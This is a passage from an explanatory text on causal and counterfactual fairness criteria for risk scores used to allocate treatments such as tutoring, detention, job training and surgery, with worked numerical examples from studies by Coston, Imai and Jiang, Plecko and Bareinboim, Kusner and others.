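In their other experiment, Coston and colleagues took a score that predicts untreated risk and post-processed it to equalise its error rates on the recorded outcomes. They used a version of Hardt, Price and Srebro's method that works on scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no flags. This version requires generalised error rates, which are better when lower, like ordinary error rates. The generalised false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people who have the bad outcome. The generalised false positive rate is the average score among those who don't.

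| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| False negatives on recorded outcomes, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| False negatives on recorded outcomes, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False negatives on untreated outcomes, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False negatives on untreated outcomes, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False positives on untreated outcomes, before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False positives on untreated outcomes, after | 0.30 | 0.34 |

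The original score already treated the groups equally on untreated outcomes, which are the ones that matter. The correction removed a difference of 0.02 on the recorded outcomes but created one of 0.06 on the untreated outcomes, to the disadvantage of the group that had been getting less treatment. Because the treatment is beneficial, Coston and colleagues conclude that the correction worsened the discrimination in who was treated.

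The 0.06 understates the damage to the less-treated group. Before the correction, in both groups, people who would have the bad outcome without treatment scored 0.17 higher on average than people who wouldn't. Afterwards the difference was 0.12 in the more-treated group and 0.02 in the less-treated group, where the score barely distinguished people who needed treatment from people who didn't.

Post-processing can't add information to a score, so it often equalises groups by making predictions worse in the group where the score appears more accurate. In the less-treated group, treatment had changed fewer outcomes, so the recorded outcomes were closer to the untreated ones and a good score appeared accurate. In the more-treated group, many people with high scores had done well because of treatment, so their scores were counted as errors. The method therefore had to worsen predictions more in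 the less-treated group to make the score appear equally accurate in both.

Coston and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker treatment and with a smaller bias in who got it. In the table, a strong bias means that the odds of treatment are about five times as high for a person in the favoured group as for an equally risky person in the other group. With a weak bias, they are about twice as high.

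| Effect of treatment | Bias in who gets it | False negatives after correction, more-treated group | False negatives after correction, less-treated group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Cuts risk by 90% | Strong | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Cuts risk by 90% | Weak | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Cuts risk by 70% | Strong | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Cuts risk by 70% | Weak | 0.64 | 0.65 |

These are rates on the untreated outcomes, and all were close to 0.50 before the correction. With the weaker treatment, the gap between the groups nearly disappears, but only because the correction harms both about equally, so an auditor who looks only at the gap would miss the harm.

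### Why the harmed group changes

The group with more treatment loses in the school district, while the group with less treatment loses in the post-processing experiment. Both can happen with the same pupils, as in the classroom where only boys could attend tutoring. Without tutoring, 40 of the 100 boys and 40 of the 100 girls would fail, but 20 of those boys passed because they were tutored.

Suppose first that the school trains a score on the gradebook, and the score predicts recorded results perfectly. It flags the 20 boys and 40 girls who failed. It makes no recorded errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds and appears to need no correction. But it doesn't flag the 20 boys who passed because they had a tutor. If the school uses this score to assign next term's tutors, those boys will lose their tutors.

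Now suppose the school has a score that predicts untreated risk perfectly, and it flags all 40 boys and all 40 girls who need a tutor. In the gradebook, the false positive rate is 25% for boys and zero for girls, so an engineer applies post-processing to equalise the rates. If wrong flags and missed failures count equally, the correction with the fewest errors leaves the boys' flags alone and raises the girls' false positive rate to 25%. It does this by randomly flagging 15 of the 60 girls who don't need a tutor.

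| | Perfect score for recorded results | Perfect score for untreated risk, after correction |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Boys in need with a flag | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Girls in need with a flag | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Other boys with a flag | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Other girls with a flag | 0 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

A score trained on recorded outcomes misses need that treatment has already met, and the more-treated group has more of this need. A score that predicts the risk people would face without treatment captures it, but adjusting that score using recorded outcomes makes it worse for the group whose outcomes are recorded more accurately, which in these examples is the less-treated group.

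Here the correction adds errors by assigning tutoring to students who don't need it, while in the simulation by Coston and colleagues it mostly misses people who need help. Post-processing can produce either kind of error because it adds whichever errors increase the loss on the recorded labels least.

To predict which group will lose, an auditor therefore has to know what the model was trained to predict. "More treated" is also shorthand, since a group can be affected in the same way if its members benefit more from treatment. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warn that a medical model could therefore pass a fairness check on recorded outcomes while discriminating against one of the groups.

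They also argue that checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. A hospital that compares men with women and then Black patients with white patients can miss a problem that mainly affects Black women, especially if they are a small share of its patients. Equalising error rates by sex alone would not address that problem and could make it worse.

Recorded and untreated error rates can agree. Coston and colleagues prove that equality on one can imply equality on the other, but only under conditions they consider unlikely in practice.

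### When the treatment is a burden

In these results, a missed person counts as harmed because tutoring and medical treatment help people. Detention before trial is different because judges use it to stop people from committing crimes, and it harms the person detained.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, note that a detained defendant presumably can't reoffend, so Y1 is 0 for everyone. Detention is therefore a treatment that always prevents the outcome, and the classroom figures apply here too. For example, two groups might each have 100 defendants, 40 of whom would reoffend if released. The court detains 20 of those 40 in the first group and none in the second.

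A score trained on the record flags only 20 of the 40 likely reoffenders in the first group. In a tutoring scheme, missing people this way would harm the group with more treatment. Here, 20 people who would otherwise be in jail go free, and the harm falls on any victims, who may well live in the same neighbourhoods. The second group can still complain that the score is stricter with them than with equally risky people in the first.

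Correcting a score for untreated risk against the record does more harm in court than in the classroom. The correction flags 15 people in the second group who would not have reoffended, and a court that follows the score will detain them. In the classroom, the same error gave 15 girls a tutor they didn't need. When the treatment is a burden, a false positive can deprive someone of their liberty, so an auditor should look first at the false positive rate measured against untreated outcomes. A treatment can also be both a help and a burden, as when a child welfare investigation protects a child but is an ordeal for the family.

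In actual detention data, Y1 isn't 0 for everyone. Mishler and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 5,278 people in Broward County, Florida. They counted someone as detained if the person stayed in jail for more than three days after arrest. The outcome was reoffending within two years, which leaves most people who spend a few weeks in jail plenty of time to reoffend.

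The news organisation ProPublica had found higher recorded false positive rates for Black defendants and higher recorded false negative rates for white defendants in these data. Mishler and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated error rates on untreated outcomes. By their definition, 32% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were detained, so treatment may have had little chance to distort the comparison. They offer the analysis as an illustration because they can't tell whether its causal assumptions hold.

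### After the score changes decisions

A correction based on recorded outcomes can also stop working once people use the score. Mishler and Dalmasso show that a score with equal recorded error rates in training can have unequal ones in use, even if the population stays the same. A change in who gets treated can cause this on its own, and scores are usually introduced to make such a change.

Their example concerns loan applicants, and here Y = 1 is a good outcome: the applicant becomes a homeowner. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner without the loan and an 81% chance with it. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants of either sex, so about 45% become homeowners. A score based only on income predicts that no low-income applicant will become a homeowner, which is correct for about 55% of them in both sexes.

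Lenders then approve more low-income applicants of the sex with lower average income. If they approve 90% of them (an illustrative figure), about 76% of these applicants become homeowners, and the score's negative prediction is right only 24% of the time. For the other sex, it is still right 55% of the time. The score now fails the test of having the same meaning in both groups, because lenders helped people who had been predicted not to become homeowners.

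The change in the school district would be larger. Flagged pupils now get a tutor, and most of those in need then pass. Under the same assumptions as before, the false negative rate on recorded results would rise from 20% in both groups to 77% in the minority and 73% in the majority. Someone auditing the score a year later would find that it missed most of the pupils who failed. An engineer who used the new results to correct the score would be correcting for the effects of the tutoring that pupils received because of their scores.

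Equal flag rates aren't affected in this way, because they don't involve outcomes. Error rates on untreated outcomes also stay the same as long as the population and treatment effects don't change, which is one reason Mishler and Dalmasso prefer them.

### Later tests and evidence from real data

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, adapted the simulation of Coston and colleagues to test a method that searches for subgroups in which a score performs differently, so that the auditor doesn't have to name them in advance. Like Coston and colleagues, they warn that effective treatment can make a well-calibrated score seem to overestimate risk.

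This supports the diagnosis but doesn't test the corrections again. It also suggests that an automated search using recorded outcomes could mistake well-treated patients for victims of a biased score, and a correction would then lower their scores. Neher and Wolfson avoid this by searching on estimated untreated outcomes instead.

There is less evidence from real services. Coston and colleagues didn't try the corrections on the Allegheny County child welfare data, because Black and white families there already had similar outcome rates and error rates. The tutoring results come from a model with chosen parameters. Together, the two studies show how standard corrections can cause harm, but not how often they do.

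The closest thing to a test on real records is Zezulka and Genin's (2024) study of Swiss unemployment services, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*. Their simulation included 32,148 people who registered as unemployed in 2003. The bad outcome was staying unemployed for another 12 months, which happened to 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

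They first estimated how much each of six programmes would help each person. Vocational training and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. They then trained three risk scores on the recorded outcomes. One had no fairness constraint, one had to give men and women similar scores overall, and one had to satisfy equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal false negative rates across groups. Finally, they simulated a policy that starts with the people at highest risk and gives each the most effective programme with a place left.

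| | Women | Men | Gap |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Before any score | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Unconstrained score | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Unconstrained score, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

The constraint made women worse off and men better off than the unconstrained score would have. With the existing number of places, it also slightly widened the gap. The differences are small at first but grow when there are more places in the programmes that work. The constraint on overall scores also widened the gap relative to the unconstrained score.

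Women really were at higher risk, and the unconstrained score reflected this. The constraints understated women's risk by pulling their scores towards men's, so men received places that would otherwise have gone to women. This mechanism differs from the one in the school district because it could occur even if no past treatment had changed the recorded outcomes. The study is therefore independent evidence that equalising a score can disadvantage the group it is meant to protect, but it doesn't replicate the problem of treatment hiding need.

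It is also a partial counterexample to the most extreme result of the tutoring model. Women did better under every policy in the table, including the constrained ones, than they had without a score, because the simulated service matched people to programmes much better than the real one had. The estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both who entered a programme and who found work. Zezulka and Genin argue that anyone who wants to impose a fairness constraint should first forecast what it will do to people's outcomes, not that such constraints always make things worse.

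## Choosing the outcomes on which groups should match

Since corrections based on the recorded outcome Y can take help away from people who were benefiting, an obvious remedy is to keep the familiar fairness criteria but replace Y with the untreated outcome Y0. Coston and colleagues do this for three criteria:

- Counterfactual base-rate parity requires the same share of each group to be at risk of the bad outcome without treatment, so P(Y0 = 1 | A = a) must be equal across groups.
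- Counterfactual predictive parity requires a flag to mean the same risk in each group, so P(Y0 = 1 | S = s, A = a) must be equal for flagged people (s = 1) and for unflagged people (s = 0).
- Counterfactual equalized odds requires the score to flag the same share of the people at risk in each group, and the same share of everyone else, so P(S = 1 | Y0 = y, A = a) must be equal for y = 1 and for y = 0.

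Base-rate parity is a property of the population, so changing a score cannot achieve it. It matters here because reweighing adjusts the training data until the recorded base rates match. Where groups differ in how much help they need, equal base rates are the wrong goal, and one of the other two criteria may fit better. Predictive parity suits a user who judges a person's risk from a flag, while equalized odds suits one who worries about missing people in need more often in one group than in another.

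Recorded outcomes are much easier to get than the outcomes people would have had without treatment, so an auditor will want to know when matching groups on recorded outcomes is good enough.

### When equal records mean equal need

Base rates are the simplest case. Treatment lowers a group's recorded rate by the share of the group treated multiplied by the average benefit among those treated. If two groups have equal recorded rates, their rates without treatment would also be equal only if treatment lowered both by the same amount.

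Suppose 20% of each group has a recorded bad outcome. If treatment lowered the rate by 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, the rates without treatment would have been 40% and 25%. An engineer who compares the recorded rates will find nothing to correct, even though the first group needs more help than the second.

The reductions can match by coincidence. Treating 40% of one group with an average benefit of 25 points lowers its rate by 10 points, and so does treating 20% of the other with an average benefit of 50. Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect this, so they also look for conditions that would guarantee a match. For base rates, two are enough:

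1. Among people with the same untreated outcome, both groups are equally likely to get treatment.
2. Treatment and the outcome under treatment are, taken together, unrelated to group.

To prove this, suppose two groups of equal size have the same number of recorded bad outcomes. Each of these outcomes belongs either to a treated person or to an untreated person who was at risk. The second condition makes the number of treated people with bad outcomes the same in both groups, so the number of untreated people at risk must also be the same. By the first condition, these people are the same fraction of everyone at risk in both groups, so the total number at risk must match too. The proof requires that at least some people at risk went untreated, because otherwise the recorded totals could match even if the numbers at risk differed.

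Biased treatment violates the first condition. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that child welfare agencies and courts are more likely to intervene with some racial groups than with others at the same level of risk. Unequal benefit from treatment violates the second condition, as with the tutor who was effective only with boys.

For predictive parity, the same reasoning applies separately to flagged and unflagged people. Suppose half the flagged people in each group have a recorded bad outcome, but treatment prevented a bad outcome for another 20% of flagged people in one group and 5% in the other. Without treatment, 70% of flagged people in the first group would have had a bad outcome, compared with 55% in the second. Equal recorded rates would guarantee equal rates without treatment only if the flag captured everything that group membership reveals about who gets treatment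 and how they fare with it. Engineers train scores to predict outcomes, so there is little reason to expect a flag to do this.

Equalized odds is harder to preserve because it compares groups among people with the same recorded outcome, and treatment changes some people's outcomes. In the school district, the gap arose because tutoring had rescued a larger share of the minority pupils in need. A gap can also arise when treatment rescues equal shares, if the score flags a larger share of the rescued people in one group than in the other.

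The conditions that Coston and colleagues give as sufficient for equalized odds are very demanding. The groups must have equal base rates on both the recorded and the untreated outcomes. Treatment must be unrelated to group among people with the same flag and the same untreated outcome. The flag, the treatment and the outcome under treatment must also be jointly unrelated to group. Groups this similar would give an auditor little to correct.

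These results are about the true outcomes, so they hold even if the records omit something that influenced treatment. More detailed records can help an analyst estimate Y0, but they don't make the recorded outcome a better substitute for Y0.

### People with the same risk but different prospects

Coston and colleagues designed their measures mainly for services that treat the people at greatest risk. For services that treat the people most likely to respond, they suggest other measures, such as how well a score ranks people by response.

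The untreated outcome can't separate those two aims. Two pupils may both be going to fail without a tutor, but one would pass with a tutor and the other would fail regardless. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a fair decision maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike. Their criterion, principal fairness, compares people who share both potential outcomes:

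P(D = 1 | Y0, Y1, A = a) must be equal across groups.

It applies to the decision D, whereas counterfactual equalized odds, as defined above, applies to the flag S. If a service treats exactly the people it flags, D and S are the same.

With two possible outcomes, there are four types of people. Imai and Jiang illustrate them with an invented example in which a judge detains or releases defendants before trial, and the bad outcome is a new crime. Each group has 500 defendants.

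| Type of defendant | First group | Second group | Share detained in each group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Dangerous: commits a new crime either way | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable: commits one only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash: commits one only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe: commits none either way | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge detains the same share of each type in both groups, which satisfies principal fairness. But among defendants who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in the first group (66%) and 160 of 260 in the second (62%), which violates counterfactual equalized odds. The decisions also violate the criteria based on recorded data. The judge detains 50% of the first group and 44% of the second, and among people with a recorded new crime, the judge detains 60% in the first group and 50% in the second.

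All these gaps arise because the first group has more defendants who are dangerous, and the judge detains dangerous defendants most often. Imai and Jiang don't count this difference in the groups' make-up as discrimination by the judge. Someone who cares only about risk on release would disagree, because equally risky people face different chances of jail depending on their group.

Principal fairness also doesn't require decisions to be sensible, since a decision maker can meet the criterion by making the same mistakes in every group. The judge in the example detains 80% of the people who would commit a crime whether or not they were detained, but only half of those whose crimes detention would prevent. The judge also detains half of those who would commit a crime only if detained.

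The two criteria coincide when everyone has the same outcome under treatment. If nobody could commit a crime in jail, the dangerous and backlash types would disappear, and the untreated outcome would distinguish the other two. The same would hold if tutoring guaranteed a pass. But Imai and Jiang note that some detained people in their data from a real court did commit new crimes.

More generally, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same untreated outcome, the groups would fare equally well under treatment. If the groups also have the same mix of all four types, it also implies the criteria based on the recorded outcome. Imai and Jiang doubt that this is common, because past discrimination affects people's circumstances, which affect their outcomes.

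One response is to compare only people with similar backgrounds. Once an auditor accounts for a defendant's experiences, family circumstances and the history that shaped them, race may provide no further information about the defendant's type. The criteria then agree within each set of similar people. But this comparison can hide discrimination. If a court is harsh towards people from poor neighbourhoods, and most of those people belong to one group, comparing defendants only with others from the same neighbourhood will make the court look fair.

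### Why no dataset contains the pair

A more basic difficulty with principal fairness is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so even a randomised trial shows only averages, not how many people belong to each type.

Here, Y = 1 is the good outcome, getting a job. Suppose a large trial of job training finds that 50% of people get a job without the training and 70% with it. Both of the following populations would produce these results.

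| | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Helped: job only with training | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed: job only without training | 0% | 30% |
| Job either way | 50% | 20% |
| No job either way | 30% | 0% |
| Job without training | 50% | 50% |
| Job with training | 70% | 70% |

The trial shows only that the share of people helped by training exceeds the share harmed by 20 percentage points. Anyone harmed is among the 30% who don't get a job with training, so at most 30% are harmed. The share helped can therefore be anything from 20% to 50%. Enrolling more people would give more precise estimates of the share who get a job without training (50%) and with it (70%), but it wouldn't narrow this range.

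Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, prove that principal fairness therefore can't be computed in general, even from unlimited experimental data. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, had shown the same for the share who get a place among the people it would help. The upper limit Plecko and Bareinboim print for the share helped would be 70% in this example, but their limit on the share harmed implies an upper limit of 50%.

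Suppose a service has two kinds of applicant in equal numbers and gives training places only to the first kind. A trial finds the same 50% and 70% for both kinds. If training would help 50% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the service reaches 50/70, or 71%, of the people it could help. If those percentages are reversed, it reaches 29%. Both possibilities fit the trial data, and the first may be true of one group and the second of another. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell a fair service from one with a gap of 43 percentage points between groups.

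The usual solution is to assume that treatment never harms anyone. Under this assumption, the share helped is exactly 20%. Among people whom treatment would help, the share who got it equals the improvement that treatment achieved divided by the improvement it would achieve if everyone got it. In the classroom where only boys could attend tutoring, this ratio is 20/40, or 50%, for boys and zero for girls.

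Imai and Jiang's version of this calculation also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcomes. Random assignment makes that assumption unnecessary, but a trial still can't confirm that treatment harmed nobody, because benefits to a larger number of people can hide the harm. A trial can refute the no-harm assumption if it finds a kind of person who does worse on average with treatment.

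The assumption is more believable for tutoring than for surgery. It also looks doubtful for some employment services, because the Swiss study estimated that job search programmes raised the average risk of long-term unemployment.

Kallus and Zhou propose assuming that the treatment harms no more than a set share of people. The auditor works out the range of possible gaps between groups under that cap, and sees how the range widens as the cap rises. They tried this on data from a French trial with about 7,950 job seekers, in which a public programme improved outcomes by only 2.3 percentage points on average. They simulated rules that gave places to the people with the largest estimated benefit. Among people the programme would help, those over 26 appeared up to 10 percentage points less likely than younger people to get a place. They found little or no gap by sex or nationality. But because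 the programme helps so few people, allowing for even a small amount of harm makes the ranges wide.

Without good data on how treatment was assigned, the uncertainty can be much larger. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, applied principal fairness to Dutch schools, where teachers recommend an easier or harder secondary school track for each pupil. Under a reform, teachers must reconsider the recommendation if a pupil's test score reaches a cutoff. The researchers compared pupils at the cutoff with pupils one point below it.

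They assumed that a higher recommendation never causes a pupil to finish in a lower track. Even so, they could say only that between 4% and 73% of pupils were helpable, meaning they would complete a higher track if teachers recommended it but not otherwise. Which teachers had to reconsider was largely random, but the teachers chose which pupils to move up.

Letting teachers use the scores raised the share of helpable pupils with a higher recommendation by at least 6 percentage points. It also led teachers to give a higher recommendation to at least 7% of the pupils who would finish in the lower track anyway, some of whom would then have to change tracks. Ichino and colleagues conclude that the scores made recommendations fairer to immigrants and to pupils from poorer families, whom teachers had been less likely to recommend for harder tracks they could complete.

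### Matching people on expected benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim argue that a fairness criterion should use only what a decision maker can know. A doctor can't tell which patients surgery will save, but can estimate how much it improves the odds for patients with certain recorded facts. With Y = 1 still the good outcome, this expected benefit is

Δ(x) = E[Y1 − Y0 | X = x],

which equals the share of such patients who are helped minus the share who are harmed. Their criterion, benefit fairness, requires people with the same expected benefit to have the same chance of treatment in every group. An analyst can estimate Δ(x) from a trial, or from ordinary records that contain all the confounders, without assuming that treatment never harms.

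Their main example is an invented cancer clinic with equal numbers of men and women. Doctors measure the severity of each patient's illness, w, on a scale from 0 to 1. For both sexes, surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3, so it saves 10% of patients at a severity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.9. The doctors operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5, which is half of all patients. Women have regular screening and find out about their cancer earlier, so men are usually more ill when they arrive. As a result, 75% of men and 25% of women have surgery.

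This policy satisfies benefit fairness because severity determines the benefit and the doctors apply the same threshold to everyone. It violates principal fairness because, among the patients whom surgery would save, seven-eighths of the men get it but only half of the women do. Many of the women it would save are less severely ill, and the doctors can't distinguish them from the larger number of similar women whose survival doesn't depend on surgery.

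Treating people in order of expected benefit, and selecting tied people at the same rate in each group, always satisfies benefit fairness. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that this also produces the largest number of good outcomes for a given number of places, so a service with limited places doesn't have to give up good outcomes to satisfy benefit fairness.

Principal fairness can reduce the number of people saved, though in this example the reduction is small. The clinic could use different thresholds for men and women so that surgery reached the same share of savable patients of each sex, without increasing the number of operations. The example's formulas imply that this share would be 72%. Among 100 men and 100 women, surgery would save about 24 people instead of 25. Women saved would rise from about 6 to 8, and men saved would fall from about 19 to 16.

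Whether that is worth one life depends on what people are entitled to. Kallus and Zhou mention the view that everyone who would benefit from a public service has a claim to it. If so, the women have a legitimate complaint, even though no doctor could have identified them individually. Another view is that a patient's claim depends on the best available estimate of the benefit, in which case the clinic has treated everyone correctly.

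One problem with benefit fairness is that the benefit may itself result from unfairness, as the clinic might conclude about men's late diagnosis. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest either recalculating the benefit as if the patient belonged to the other sex or capping the gap in treatment rates. The recalculation raises the separate question of what such a comparison means. If the clinic instead capped the gap at 20 percentage points, it would operate on men who gain at least 21 points and women who gain at least 12, or about 60% of men and 40% of women. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) similarly finds that, in repeated decisions, a policy can't achieve benefit fairness and also have the same direct impact on both groups if they differ in how much they would benefit.

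Expected benefit also depends on what an agency chooses to record. Suppose training would help 30 of the 100 people in each of two groups and harm nobody. In the first group, the records separate 50 people with a 60% chance of benefiting from 50 with no chance. In the second, poorer records give everyone an estimated 30% chance. If 50 places go to the people with the highest expected benefit, the first group gets them all. This rule satisfies benefit fairness, yet it reaches everyone it could help in the first group and nobody in the second. The agency could reduce the gap by collecting better information, but an audit of benefit fairness alone wouldn't show that better information was needed.

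Some methods avoid these problems by requiring equal treatment rates, whatever the benefit. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing among several treatments, requires every group to have the same chance of receiving each one, on the grounds that access to opportunities shouldn't depend on characteristics such as race or sex. The criterion doesn't involve potential outcomes, so anyone with a list of decisions can check it.

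The weakness of this approach is clearest when treatment can harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a treatment that benefits patients who avoid side effects and harms the rest by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only for people with at least a 50% chance of avoiding them. If a smaller share of minority patients meets this threshold, a hospital can equalise treatment rates by treating minority patients it expects to harm and refusing majority patients it expects to help, which leaves both groups worse off.

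Expected benefit accounts for harm, but one person helped cancels out one person harmed. A treatment that helps 50% of people and harms 30% has the same Δ as one that helps 20% and harms nobody. Many doctors would consider the first treatment worse because they think harming a patient is worse than failing to save one.

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows why that view is hard to act on. It identifies when an analyst can use data to evaluate a loss that scores decisions by both potential outcomes. For each type of person, the relevant quantity is the loss from treating minus the loss from not treating. The analyst can evaluate the loss only if the sum of these differences for the two types that treatment doesn't affect equals the sum for the helped and harmed types. If treating an unaffected person adds no loss, harming someone must therefore count exactly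 as much as failing to help someone. Anyone who gives harm more weight needs to know how many people are harmed, which even a perfect trial can't reveal without further assumptions.

### When the estimated benefits are biased

Benefit fairness works only if a given estimate corresponds to the same actual benefit in each group. If a model overstates the benefit for one group, people in that group stand to gain less than people in other groups with the same estimate.

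Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that this can happen even with data from a randomised trial and a correctly specified model. Machine learning methods minimise error across everyone in the data, and they usually smooth out differences that might be noise. The remaining errors may cancel out overall without cancelling within each group, especially if the groups differ in size or in how noisy their data are. In a simulation with 150 people in one group and 100 in the other, several standard methods produced biased group averages even though the models had access to group membership. Persson and colleagues say that more data doesn't guarantee a solution either.

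An auditor can use a trial to test for this bias. Within each group, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people estimates the average benefit without a model. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the model's average predicted benefit for that group and divides the result by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence of bias.

Subtracting the whole estimated bias from the predictions can make them worse in a small group, where the estimate may be mostly noise. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of it. If the true bias is b and the standard error of its estimate is σ, the fraction that minimises the expected squared error is b²/(b² + σ²). With a bias of 4 percentage points, the fraction is 0.5 if the standard error is 4 points and 0.8 if it is 2. Because b is unknown, the analyst has to estimate the fraction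 as well.

The correction shifts every estimate in a group by the same amount, so it can change how many people from each group get treatment under a common threshold, but not how people rank within their group. A model can therefore pass the test while ranking a group's members badly. Persson and colleagues developed the method for companies that target customers, and they warn that correcting group averages can lower profits by changing whom a company targets. A public service could face a similar trade-off if better group averages led to worse choices of individuals.

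### Conflicts between the criteria

Predictive parity and equalized odds still conflict after the change of label, as the school district example shows. In that district, 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils are in need, meaning they would fail without a tutor. Suppose the district replaces its score with one that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, flagging 80% of the pupils in need and 10% of the others in each group. It would then flag 38% of the minority, of whom 84% are in need, and 24% of the majority, of whom 67% are in need.

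A flagged minority pupil is therefore at higher risk than a flagged majority pupil. The district could make flags equally informative by cutting the majority's false positive rate from 10% to about 4%, but then minority pupils who don't need a tutor would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as majority pupils who don't need one. The conflict here comes from a real difference in need, not a product of past tutoring.

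The district still has to decide which inequality matters more. If the main danger is missing pupils who need a tutor, equal detection rates are a reasonable priority, but teachers should know that 84% of flagged pupils in one group need a tutor, compared with 67% in the other. If places are scarce and tutoring helps some pupils much more than others, the district needs a trial or other good evidence about who benefits, as well as who is at risk.

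## Comparing a person with the same person in another group

All the criteria in the last section compare different people, such as boys and girls who are at risk of failing. Counterfactual fairness instead compares a person's score with the score the same person would have had in another group.

Write S(a) for the score's output if the person had belonged to group a. The output can be a flag or a number. Kusner and colleagues call a score counterfactually fair if, for everyone in group a with recorded facts x, for every possible output s and for every other group a′,

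P(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, with the same recorded facts and the same actual group, and differ only in the imagined group. Changing the imagined group can also change the facts that go into the score. For example, a woman might have had different exam marks if she had been a man all along. The definition compares probabilities because the marks she would have had are usually uncertain.

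A weaker rule would require only that changing everyone's group leave the average output the same. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule, since a score could meet it while treating half the people much worse because of their race and the other half much better.

American courts often reason in a similar way, as Anthis and Veitch (2023) note in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. In the death penalty case *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough evidence of discrimination, and it wanted evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

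### Infer, change, recompute

Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model to work out what would have been true of a person in another group. The model consists of the observed variables, some hidden background traits that none of the observed variables cause, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its causes. A causal graph is a diagram of this structure, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

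Their main example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. With illustrative numbers, the equations might be

X = U + 2A

Y = 10U.

Here U is aggression, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and X is liking for red cars. Y is the yearly number of accidents per 1,000 drivers of this kind. The two groups are the same size.

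Take a driver from group 1 with X = 6. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden trait from the facts and the group: U = 6 − 2 = 4.
2. Change the group to 0 and leave U at 4.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group: X is now 4, and the score uses this new value.

An insurer that leaves out race and fits a line to X alone predicts 15 + 5X. If it includes race (A), the best-fitting line is 10X − 20A.

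| | As a member of group 1 | As a member of group 0 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Liking for red cars | 6 | 4 |
| True accident rate | 40 | 40 |
| Prediction without race | 45 | 35 |
| Prediction with race | 40 | 40 |

The score that uses race is fair by this criterion and the one that ignores race is unfair, because the insurer needs to know a driver's race to tell how much of the driver's preference for red cars comes from aggression.

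This works because race doesn't affect accidents in the example. If red cars were themselves more dangerous, so that Y = 10U + 3X, the same driver's accident rate would be 58 in group 1 and 52 in group 0, and a perfectly accurate prediction would violate the criterion.

Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe a city that uses arrest records to estimate crime in each neighbourhood. Segregated housing has influenced where people of each race live, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. An accurate prediction of arrests would repeat the difference caused by patrols, so Kusner and colleagues want the city to predict from something race hasn't influenced.

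### What the score may use

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to use only facts that group membership doesn't influence. This requires little causal knowledge, but it often leaves almost nothing to use. For example, the score can't use prior arrests if race affects whom the police arrest, or earlier marks if sex affects how teachers treat pupils.

The alternative is to use those facts only to infer hidden traits, and then predict from the traits. An engineer might assume that a trait called knowledge raises a student's marks, with some randomness. A stronger assumption is that each mark is the sum of a part due to race and sex and a remainder specific to the student. The engineer then computes the score from the remainder.

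Both approaches treat whatever the model doesn't attribute to the group as the person's own. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. Their model explains searches, arrests and the use of force by race and a hidden trait they label "criminality". If officers were also harsher with badly dressed men of every race, the model could attribute that harshness to the men's criminality. Kusner and colleagues say the model has no solid theoretical basis and use it only to show how such an analysis works.

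Some effects of group membership may be acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, partly because women applied to more competitive courses. If women chose their courses freely, a version of the criterion allows the score to depend on that choice and blocks only the other effects of sex. Somebody has to decide which effects are acceptable, and they can't work that out from the data.

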